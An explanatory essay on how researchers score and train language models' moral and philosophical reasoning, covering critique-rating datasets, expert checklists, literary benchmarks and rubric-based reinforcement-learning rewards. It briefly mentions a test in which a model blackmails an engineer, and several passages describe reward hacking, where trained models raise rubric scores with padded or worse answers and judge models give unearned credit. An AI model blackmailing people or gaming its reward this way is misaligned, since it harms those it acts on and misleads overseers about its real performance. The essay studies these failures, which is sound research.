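Training toward virtue ethics brought no improvement. The other gains are large, but the scores aren't percentages of dilemmas. An and Du first calculated $s^f$, how often the model chose the actions that theory $f$ favors, and then converted it:

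$$\tilde{s}^f = \frac{e^{s^f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s^{f'}/\tau}}$$

This makes the three scores add to 1, and a small $\tau$ magnifies the differences between them. If $\tau$ were 0.1, a model that agreed with the three theories 50%, 50% and 60% of the time would score 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, almost the same as Qwen's scores before reinforcement learning. The utilitarian copy's 0.964 would then mean that it agreed with utilitarianism about 40 percentage points more often than with the other theories, which is still a substantial effect.

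The reported scores are also the best each copy reached on the test dilemmas during training, which makes the results look better. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then got worse. The test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones, so the results show that the training carried over to new cases of a similar kind. Because every copy received a reward for its verdicts, the experiment can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

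### Conduct that everyone approves of

An and Du's two successful copies would give opposite verdicts on the wounded soldier, and each would be correct by its own answer key. A model can therefore come to agree more with a chosen standard without getting better at moral judgment. Anthropic's standard is its constitution. The choice of standard hardly matters for blackmail, because almost any moral theory condemns what Alex does to Kyle. In Maya's case, rewriting the advice to fit the constitution better may only bring it closer to the views of the people who wrote that document.

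The blackmail test also grades only the outcome, so a model passes if it doesn't blackmail Kyle, however it reasoned. Contested questions are often about how much weight each consideration deserves, and a model can reliably avoid blackmail without being good at judging that.

Evidence from more ambiguous cases is less encouraging. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made models' moral verdicts only slightly more stable, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that rewarding moral arguments did not improve moral judgment. Claude probably learned more than a way of writing, since Anthropic's results show that its actions changed too. Researchers would have to test whether its judgment also improved by giving it dilemmas that decency and deference don't settle, and having people who disagree about the verdict check each step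 of its argument.

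## Scoring an argument when its conclusion cannot be checked

Two ethicists who disagree about whether Maya may tell Tom's employer can both see that the altered step 3 is a bad argument, because showing that telling would work doesn't rule out gentler options. If this is typical, researchers can score a model's arguments without knowing which verdicts are right. Several teams have tried this, mostly by having experts rate arguments or list what a good answer should contain.

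### Why arguments might be easier to judge than conclusions

Cooper and colleagues built their collection of rated criticisms on the premise that people can judge an objection without deciding whether the position it challenges is true. They illustrate this with utilitarianism. Suppose Alice defends the theory. Bob could object that our intuitions about cases like the runaway boxcar don't depend only on consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when infinite amounts of good are at stake. Both objections are sensible. The first challenges a more central part of the theory, while the second is harder to dispute. If Alice had said that she was only discussing finite amounts of good, the second would be nearly irrelevant.

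Cooper and colleagues admit they can't easily justify the premise in theory. Instead, they point out that few big philosophical debates have ended, yet people on both sides agree that many of the same arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This only partly supports the premise, because philosophers can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about whether it succeeds.

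The premise is weakest when an argument assumes the disputed verdict. If a critic of Maya's rationale writes only that promises of secrecy must be kept whatever the consequences, a rater can't judge how strong the criticism is without taking a side on step 4.

### Rating 951 critiques

Each item in the dataset pairs a position, which can be anything from one line to a long essay, with a critique of it. Experts rated 951 critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

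| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one problem |
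| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The overall rating starts from strength multiplied by centrality. A product of 0.25 means that someone who fully believed the position should lower their confidence by a quarter. The rubric gives appeals to authority a strength of 0, so the objection "Most ethicists would keep the promise" would score 0 as a critique of Maya's rationale, even if it were true. The objection "The rationale never shows that telling is the only way to protect the children" would score highly against the altered version, because the verdict depends on that step.

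Emery Cooper rated almost every critique, usually taking 5 to 15 minutes for a short one, and five other people rated smaller shares. To test their agreement, four of the raters scored the same 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing the differences, under instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. They narrowed most of the large disagreements to within 0.3. In one case they largely agreed about a critique's strength but disagreed about whether its conclusion was right, as the premise predicts.

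Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, largely because the raters disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. Judging an argument that appeals to intuition can require the same contested intuitions as judging its conclusion.

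The raters agreed less before they talked. On 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, on a measure that combines the dimensions, while GPT-5's differed from hers by 0.208. Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that a different group might have produced different results.

### Measuring a model's ranking errors

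To score a model, Cooper and colleagues ask it to rate the critiques too, and check whether it puts them in the same order as the expert. Take two critiques of the same position, where the expert's overall ratings are $r_i > r_j$ and the model's are $m_i$ and $m_j$. The error for that pair is

$$
e_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m_i > m_j \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if } m_i = m_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } m_i < m_j \end{cases}
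$$

They average the errors over all pairs for a position, then over positions. Confusing an excellent critique with a terrible one therefore costs a lot, and confusing two similar ones costs little. Here are invented ratings for three critiques of Maya's rationale with the altered step 3:

| Critique | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| It never rules out gentler ways to protect the children | 0.9 | 0.7 |
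| It doesn't say why preventing deaths outweighs a promise | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| It ignores the complexity of the situation | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The model correctly ranks the vague third critique below the other two, so those two pairs add no error. It puts the other two in the wrong order, which adds 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The average error over the three pairs is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. Random ratings would get each pair wrong half the time, for an expected error of (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.30.

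On the real dataset, random ratings had an error of 0.173. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, followed by o3-pro with 0.083. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090 and GPT-4o 0.146, while GPT-4.1 nano did no better than random ratings. The newest of these models came out in August 2025.

### Whether thinking longer helps

All the models reasoned step by step before giving a rating. Some also have a "thinking" mode, in which they first write a longer chain of thought, which reinforcement learning has made effective in mathematics and coding. Using this mode made little difference: Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error.

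Cooper and colleagues guess that training on checkable problems doesn't carry over to conceptual ones. If they're right, better mathematical reasoning may not bring better moral reasoning. But the models already reasoned in writing without the special mode, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is useless for this task. A follow-up post, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, compared ratings with and without written reasoning. With it, Claude Opus 4.8's error fell from 0.065 to 0.050, while the error of a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, fell only from 0.108 to 0.100. The test was small, but it suggests that written reasoning helps at least one newer model somewhat.

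The dataset, now called LMCA, has since grown to 1,461 critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives it a 60% weight in a broader score. In the index's August 2026 results, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 out of 100, and scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Epoch AI explains that the LMCA part is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on that part and about 91 on the whole index.

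Another fifth of the index tests whether a model's answers are consistent, which requires no expert opinion about arguments. One test asks one copy of the model how probable A is and another copy how probable "A and B" is. The second probability should never be higher than the first. Inconsistent answers are a clear sign of bad reasoning, but a model can also be consistently wrong.

Agreement between models and people looks lower when the human ratings are less careful. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, compared 12 open models with crowd workers who had chosen the better of two arguments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model reached 0.493. Only one crowd worker had judged each pair, so the data can't show how often two workers would have disagreed.

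### A fluent mistake about Aunt Dahlia

The argument about Aunt Dahlia tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that she believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and it concludes that he ought to. The dataset includes two critiques of it that start in nearly the same words. Both grant that the argument is valid but deny that it gets from "is" to "ought". One traces the failure to the first premise, on the grounds that it already contains an "ought", and the other traces it to the second.

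Three experts gave the critique of the first premise overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. That premise uses the word "ought" only to report what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody has moral obligations could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that she believes in God. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, and the critique that explained this got 0.95, 1 and 1.

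Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9. It correctly identified the first premise as grammatically descriptive, which is the fact it needed to reject the critique, but then argued that the content of the belief brings a hidden moral claim into the premise. It praised the critique for spotting what it called a well-known fallacy. The explanation is orderly and uses the right vocabulary, so it would probably have impressed a grader looking for signs of philosophical competence.

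The experts could agree so closely here because the mistake is almost a logical one. Many faults in moral arguments are less clear-cut, as the disagreement about freedom and legs shows.

### Recognizing the writer instead of the argument

A judge model could also score well on the dataset by learning to recognize who wrote each critique, without following the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves have a distinct style and are almost always strong. The human raters didn't see the source of a critique, but they could often tell when a model had written it.

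Before any training on the ratings, Qwen 3.6-27B had the opposite problem and overrated AI writing. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that, among held-out critiques the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, Qwen gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After fine-tuning on expert ratings, it gave none of them such a high score.

The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques to check whether Qwen had simply learned to distrust AI prose. When they trained one copy for longer, on only 262 critiques, its error on new critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053, and it improved almost as much on Mandarin translations. Learning this much from so few examples suggests that the training mostly drew out an ability Qwen already had, which is also the researchers' interpretation.

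Rewording rules out dependence on exact phrases, but other superficial cues can survive a paraphrase. The two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument offer a better test, because they are written in nearly the same style, but one is good and the other is bad. A judge that can tell the good critique from the bad one in many such pairs must be using something besides style.

### Checklists for moral reasoning

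Rating whole arguments takes a lot of expert time, because an expert has to rate each new one. *MoReBench* (2025, published at ICLR 2026) has experts do the work in advance. For each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, an expert listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid. In one dilemma, a climber on a Himalayan expedition shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the leader must decide whether to turn back and lose the season's research.

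The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, who wrote 23,018 criteria. Each criterion covers a single point and has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. A second expert reviewed every list. A judge model then decides which criteria a response meets. The score runs from 0, for a response that meets every negative criterion and no positive one, to 100, for the reverse. This amounts to

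$$
s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |p_j|\, c_j}{\sum_j |p_j|},
$$

where $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

To test whether the lists favor one verdict, the researchers asked experts to write good arguments for opposite choices in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and the difference was not significant. The scores also separated arguments that experts had deliberately written at low, medium and high quality. Both results support the idea that one can score reasoning without settling the verdict. However, a deliberately bad argument is probably easier to detect than one with a single faulty step.

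### Mentioning without weighing

Suppose an ethicist wrote this short list for Maya's case:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the danger to the children | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies Maya's promise | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that Tom has refused to stop driving | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that Tom may lose his job | +1 | Yes | No |
| Checks whether anything short of telling would protect the children | +3 | No | Yes |
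| Recommends a specific action | +2 | Yes | No |
| Suggests sabotaging the bus | −3 | No | No |

Response A lists the promise, the danger, Tom's refusal and his job, and recommends telling the employer, but it never explains how these considerations affect one another. Response B explains why each of the gentler options would fail, but it omits Tom's job and makes no recommendation. Both satisfy 13 of the 16 points and score 81. Response A gets 3 of its points for not suggesting sabotage, and a blank response would get those points too.

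The wording of the criteria also matters. If the fifth had been whether the response "explains why Maya cannot both keep her promise and protect the children", a judge model might have accepted the altered step 3, which offers an explanation that doesn't work.

The real lists are longer, and about a quarter of their criteria concern how well a response integrates the considerations. A response that only mentioned things would miss most of these. The benchmark reports these criteria separately, along with four other groups. The last column gives the average for 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025:

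| What the criteria cover | Share of criteria | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 39% | 52.7% |
| Clear reasoning | 13% | 53.6% |
| Logical integration of considerations | 24% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 16% | 50.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 8% | 81.1% |

Models did slightly worse at integrating considerations than at anything else. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that relying too heavily on an AI chess tutor could make students play worse in upcoming tournaments, whereas GPT-5 mini connected the coaches' worry about independent thinking to the competition.

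These figures are hard to compare because they describe the models' chains of thought, not their final answers. Some companies release only summaries of a model's thinking, which may leave out points that the model considered. The length of the reasoning also matters. The smallest or middle-sized model scored highest in each of five model families, and the researchers suggest that small models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. To correct for this, they also calculate each model's score per 1,000 characters of reasoning, based on its average length. A model that scores 60 with an average of 2,000 characters then gets 30, while one that scores 40 with 1,000 characters keeps its 40. With this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families. Because the ranking depends so much on length, it is weak evidence of which model weighs considerations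 best.

The judge model is another source of error. Its decisions agreed only moderately well with the experts', scoring 76 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for the group of responses it handled worst. GPT-5, the best judge tested, scored 77 and cost about 80 times as much.

### Scoring a reading of a text

An interpretation can be checked against more facts than an ethical judgment can, because it has to fit the words on the page. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test literary and linguistic analysis. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions, each with an ideal answer, and human assessors gave each response from 17 models 0, 1 or 2 points.

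Many of the questions contain a trap. One quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. A good answer has to reject the premise, because Othello doesn't yet suspect her and "wretch" was a term of tenderness. Another asks what someone means by "Drop the lore man" after a friend offers a lot of backstory. It could mean "tell me" or "leave it out", and only an answer that gives both readings earns full credit. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave only one reading, and their readings were opposite.

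Claude Fable 5 did best, with 72.3% of the available points, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%. Literary analysis was a weak area, averaging 35.1% across all models, compared with 48.1% for propositional logic. All 17 models got zero when asked to analyze Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot.

In a separate set of scores, GPT-5.6 Sol judged the models' answers to reworded versions of the questions. Answers on literary analysis averaged 83.7% for relevance but only 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for covering the points in the ideal answer. The models usually wrote about the right subject without supplying the analysis the question called for.

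Foster and colleagues can therefore score whether a reading fits the text, notices an ambiguity and includes what an expert considers essential. They can score less well whether a reading improves on the expert's. A critic who found a new and convincing explanation of the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* might lose points for leaving out the expected one. About 50 of the ideal answers are only examples of a good answer, so assessors had to use their own judgment for those. Only one human assessor scored each response, so nobody knows how often two scholars would have agreed. The assessor could also see which model had written the response.

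Sol and the human assessors ranked the models almost identically, but this doesn't make Sol's individual scores reliable. Its average score for a model on a single question differed from the human score by at least a point about a fifth of the time, although some of the difference may come from the rewording. Qwen3 14B, a smaller judge, misjudged one model's explanation of a joke in which Jane asks Rob where he got a gardener's number, and he answers as if "number" meant his flashy shirt. The explanation invented a vinyl record and a song about a gardener. Qwen gave it full marks for explaining a double meaning, while Sol gave it zero. Errors like Qwen's matter more when a developer uses the scores as rewards, because training could make such answers more common.

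### Writing down how the premises support the conclusion

Checklists and ideal answers are easier to apply when an argument states its inferences. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a system that requires this. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026), a guest post on Daily Nous, describes the system as coordinating many AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments and examine objections. Each argument it records has premises, a conclusion and an explicit claim about how the premises support the conclusion. This support claim can have its own grounds and face objections.

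In Maya's case, the original step 3 starts from the facts that Tom has refused to stop driving and that nobody else knows. Its support claim would be something like "given these facts, nothing short of telling would protect the children." A critic could reply that Maya hasn't tried Tom's sister, and the system could record the objection against that claim without changing the rest of the argument. The altered step 3 would need a much stranger support claim, such as "if telling would work, nothing else would," which few people would accept once they saw it written down.

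Pensatura also uses Lean, the proof checker, on arguments that it can put into formal language. Lean would pass the argument about Aunt Dahlia, so a person or a model would have to challenge the claim that both premises are plain facts. Support claims can't remove the need for judgment either. Anyone can ask for the grounds of a support claim, and then for the grounds of those grounds, so at some point a reader has to decide that an inference is good enough.

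The system is a working prototype that so far covers only philosophical questions about AI research. Clay is asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success, so its standard of quality is still undecided. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, introduces the post with doubts about treating philosophy as a way of producing answers.

### Judging whole essays

The first AI Philosophy Competition relies on experts' judgment of complete essays. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to write most of each essay, though people could give it some guidance. Entrants had to report how they produced each essay. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

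Judges of this caliber can notice an original idea or a subtle mistake that nobody thought to put on a checklist. They may disagree about what makes philosophy good, and their rankings will be more informative if they publish their reasons. Even an excellent winning essay would show only what AI can produce when people choose the topic, guide the work and select the best result. If a person suggested the decisive objection, the essay could deserve its prize without showing that the model can find such objections itself. The reports on how entrants produced their essays should help show whether such an objection came from a person or the model.

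## Rewarding good arguments with reinforcement learning

A judge model that grades arguments well can still be a bad source of rewards for training. If it slightly overrates confident prose, every round of reinforcement learning pushes the model being trained further toward that style, so a small bias can have a large effect.

### Where the reward comes from

Developers have tried several kinds of reward for questions that a program can't mark right or wrong, but most of the evidence for these rewards still comes from questions with known answers.

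| Reward | What it assumes | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | Experts or models can list the merits of a good answer in advance | Mostly medicine and science, often with reference answers |
| Probability of a reference answer | Somebody knows the right answer | Reading comprehension and medical questions, all with known answers |
| A model's own step probabilities | The model can already recognize a bad step | Mathematics, with known answers |
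| Pairwise judgments | The judge can recognize the better argument, and better arguments lead to better verdicts | Moral dilemmas, among other tasks |

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned checklists into rewards. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually working from a reference answer. A judge model then decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weight of those criteria as a share of the total weight, as in MoReBench.

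One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. With the weights the researchers gave the criteria in training, a response that met every criterion except stating the safe dose would still earn 81% of the reward.

The method worked better when the judge saw the checklist but gave a single overall rating. A small model trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than one trained on a judge's ratings without a checklist. Writing the checklists from reference answers also helped. In a separate comparison, a model trained with such checklists scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for one trained with checklists written without reference answers.

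Other methods reward reasoning that makes a known answer more probable. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, extend this to individual steps. They show the model a question together with its answer, have it write several chains of reasoning, and keep the chain that makes the answer most probable. When the model later attempts the question without the answer, each step before the last earns

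$$r_{\text{step}}(z_i) = \max_t \left[\log p(s_t \mid q, z_1, \dots, z_i) - \log p(s_t \mid q, \text{masked text})\right],$$

where $q$ is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_i$ are the steps so far, and $s_t$ is the rest of the reference chain from point $t$. The second term repeats the calculation with the attempted steps masked. If the steps raise the probability of the remaining chain from 2% to 10%, the reward is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. A sound step can therefore earn something even if the attempt ends in a wrong answer.

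This method raised average accuracy on DROP, a reading comprehension test, to 70.7%, compared with 68.4% for the best method without step rewards. In Maya's case, somebody would first have to supply the verdict, and the model would then compose reasons for it. The altered step 3 ends in the same words as the original, so it would probably make the rest of the reference chain about as likely as the original does.

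The step scorer that Gadetsky and colleagues trained needs no answer. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and look at the probability that a language model gives to each sign. The score for a first mistake at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

Suppose that, for Maya's altered rationale, the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.8 after step 2, 0.3 after step 3 and 0.8 after step 4. A first mistake at step 3 scores $\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8 + \ln 0.7$, or −0.69. A first mistake at step 2 scores −1.71, and no mistake at all scores −1.76, so step 3 is the most plausible first mistake. But if the model gives the altered step a plus sign with probability 0.9, the rationale passes. The method can make a model's existing judgment more usable, but it doesn't use outside evidence to correct that judgment.

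In mathematics, one small model trained on these scores did 4 percentage points better than a copy rewarded for correct answers. The scores also held up better against reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better) than those of a scorer trained on human labels, though they eventually failed for one of the three models.

### More points for a worse answer

Rubric rewards have raised scores on moral dilemmas too. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the expert checklists from MoReBench as rewards for two small models. With the best training method, one model's score rose from 0.37 to 0.67 and the other's from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. But the test used the same kind of checklist as the reward, so we can't tell whether the models learned to weigh considerations better or just to mention more of them.

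Zhang and colleagues also found that high-scoring answers to a moral dilemma resembled one another more than high-scoring solutions to a mathematics problem did. They conclude that training for moral reasoning doesn't need special methods to preserve variety. But the answers may be alike because a long checklist favors those that cover everything on it.

A model's rubric score can rise while its answers get worse by other measures. In a medical experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model using the weighted sum of checklist criteria as the reward. The model's coverage of detailed checklists, the usual measure of success, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with more than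 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The weighted sum gives two points of equal weight the same reward, even if one is as easy as reminding a patient to drink water and the other takes clinical skill, like deciding whether the patient needs an ambulance. Before training the model, the researchers tested this incentive by editing its answers. Adding a mention of a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

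Their remedy is to group criteria so that a response gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. On the short checklist for Maya's case in the previous section, Response A, which never considered gentler options, and Response B, which did, both scored 81. Suppose the ethicist groups three criteria: the danger to the children, Tom's refusal to stop driving, and the check for gentler options. Response A then loses all 8 of the group's points instead of only the 3 for gentler options, and its score falls to 50. Response B still scores 81.

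In the medical experiment, combining grouping with explicit conditions for failing a group raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage also varied by subject. In writing and everyday dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one. In science, two judge models disagreed completely.

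Grouping can't help if the judge gives credit for something that isn't in the response. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit" and reports that judges in medical tasks gave high scores for criteria even when the response lacked the required information. A judge that accepts the altered step 3 as a check for gentler options would make the same kind of mistake.

### Research plans that experts preferred

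The best evidence that rubric rewards can improve judgment comes from research planning. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract research goals from published papers, with ten requirements for a good plan for each goal. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write plans, which a frozen copy of the original model graded.

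Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. The details are more mixed:

| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which investigation is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which plan would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
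| Which plan is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which plan is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The preference for soundness is encouraging because that question covered issues such as competing hypotheses and confounders (other factors that could explain a result). Experts also judged the plans directly, so the result doesn't depend on the grader used in training. But they judged only the written plans, which nobody carried out.

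Several precautions may have helped. Plans could be no longer than 750 words, which limited the reward for padding. The grader gave credit for a requirement only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. In tests with a smaller model, a stronger judge found that plans satisfied about 30% of requirements when the grader used these guidelines, and about 20% when it checked only whether the plan addressed each requirement.

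Even so, the grader eventually became unreliable. After about 120 training steps, its scores kept rising but the stronger judge's scores no longer kept pace, and plans began to fill with unnecessary detail, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. They suggest that the training drew out a planning ability the model already had. Fine-tuning the smaller model to imitate reference plans led it to copy their style, down to the first word, but reduced the share of requirements it satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4%.

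### Moral dilemmas from four novels

Moral dilemmas offer much less to check than research plans, which have requirements that someone can extract from a paper. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, three researchers at Google DeepMind therefore tried rewarding the quality of the argument itself. They started from the hypothesis that a model that argues better will also judge better.

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model extracted 185 candidates and translated the facts and two competing duties in each into logical statements. A program called Z3 then checked whether a person could fulfill either duty but not both, which left 156 dilemmas. In the example given to the extracting model, a man must choose between feeding a starving child and obeying the law against theft because he has no legal way to get bread.

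Maya's duties would be to keep her promise and to protect the children. Z3 would confirm that these conflict if the facts included the statement that only telling would protect them. It can't check whether that statement is true or settle which duty matters more. The researchers note that their encoding leaves open questions such as whether preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, which is Maya's step 4.

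The researchers paired every dilemma with five ethical frameworks (Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which made 780 prompts. The model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 that they call 4B, wrote eight answers to each prompt from the assigned point of view. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of answers twice, once in each order, using a list of 15 qualities such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections. Only its overall preference counted toward the reward. If that preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

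### From comparisons to a reward

To turn wins and ties into a reward, the researchers gave each answer a strength $s$ and estimated it with a tie-aware preference model, the Rao-Kupper model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}$$

The number $\nu$ is greater than 1 and allows for ties. If $\nu$ is 2 and two answers are equally strong, each has a one-third chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is also one-third. If one answer is instead stronger by 1, it wins with probability 0.58, loses with probability 0.15 and ties with probability 0.27.

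The reward is the strength minus a penalty for being longer than the other answers to the same prompt, equal to 0.3 for each standard deviation above their average length. An answer's advantage, which decides whether training makes it more or less likely, is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers, which was eight in the experiment. This is called a leave-one-out advantage because the average leaves out the answer being scored. Suppose Maya's case has only three answers. Answer A beats both others, while B and C tie, and the fitted strengths of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. A is one standard deviation longer than average, B is of average length, and C is one standard deviation shorter than average.

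| Answer | Strength | Length penalty | Reward | Average of the other two | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | +0.55 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

Training makes A more likely, B less likely, and C very slightly less likely. The advantages always add to zero, so at least one answer gets a positive advantage unless all the rewards are equal. If all three answers contained the altered step 3, training would still reinforce whichever one the judge scored highest. The length penalty is also relative, so it can't stop all the answers from getting longer together. In the experiment, the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words.

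### More decisive without better judgment

The researchers tested the model on three sets of questions that it hadn't trained on. The first contains ambiguous dilemmas with the options in either order. The second contains posts from people asking for advice, including pairs that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. In the third, the model has to give the moral of a fable. The researchers also tested the untrained model with four worked examples of the desired behavior in its prompt.

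| Percentage of cases | Untrained | Trained on arguments | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | No comparable test |

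Training halved the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the options, the kind of inconsistency that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers. The model's advice also became more direct, but the model still sided with the narrator about as often as before. In Maya's case, this would mean telling Maya that she may go to the employer and telling Tom that Maya should have kept her promise. The model became more likely to accept the user's description of the problem and slightly worse at interpreting fables.

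The figures for indirect advice and framing are less certain because the tested model scored its own replies. With a larger Gemma model as the judge, both changes went in the same direction, but the untrained model accepted the user's framing in 54.3% of replies, not 5.2%. The other three measures don't need a judge.

The style of the arguments changed a great deal. Between the model's first and second pass through the dilemmas, its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, but only 0.26 after adjusting for the longer answers. "Because" became less common and "thus" more common, as the model justified its claims less and derived obligations from them more. "May" and "might" also became more common, so the model wasn't simply becoming dogmatic.

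Most of these changes went in the same direction under all five frameworks. After training, the model even used less Kantian vocabulary when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument, which suggests that it was learning a general style of giving verdicts. The reward helps explain this, because answers with more "must" and "should" tended to receive higher rewards than other answers to the same prompt. No other feature of style was as strongly associated with the reward.

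### Why agreement with people was not enough

The researchers had checked the judge against human ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. When the judge had a stable preference, its choice matched the human ratings 78.5% of the time. A larger Gemma model agreed with three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. A developer could reasonably have taken these results as a sign that the reward was safe to use.

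However, the check used arguments written by people, while training used the model's own. When people strongly preferred one argument in a pair, the judge's choice matched theirs 93.3% of the time, but when they had little preference, it matched only 55.0% of the time. Eight answers by one model to one prompt are probably closer in quality than arguments by different people. If so, training would depend heavily on comparisons where the judge is least reliable, and a slight bias toward the word "must" could decide many of them.

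The raters also judged the quality of arguments, which doesn't tell us whether the verdicts were right. A judge could agree perfectly with people about which arguments are persuasive and still reward a persuasive defense of a bad verdict. No person evaluated the trained model's answers, so its arguments may have improved even though its performance on the moral tests didn't.

The judge was the same model, so training had changed it too. When it had a stable preference, it still agreed with people about as often as before. But it left 47.3% of the human-written pairs unresolved, up from 33.5%, mostly because its preference changed with the order of the arguments. Although the trained model had become more consistent when giving moral advice, it compared arguments less consistently, so it hadn't learned to ignore order in general.

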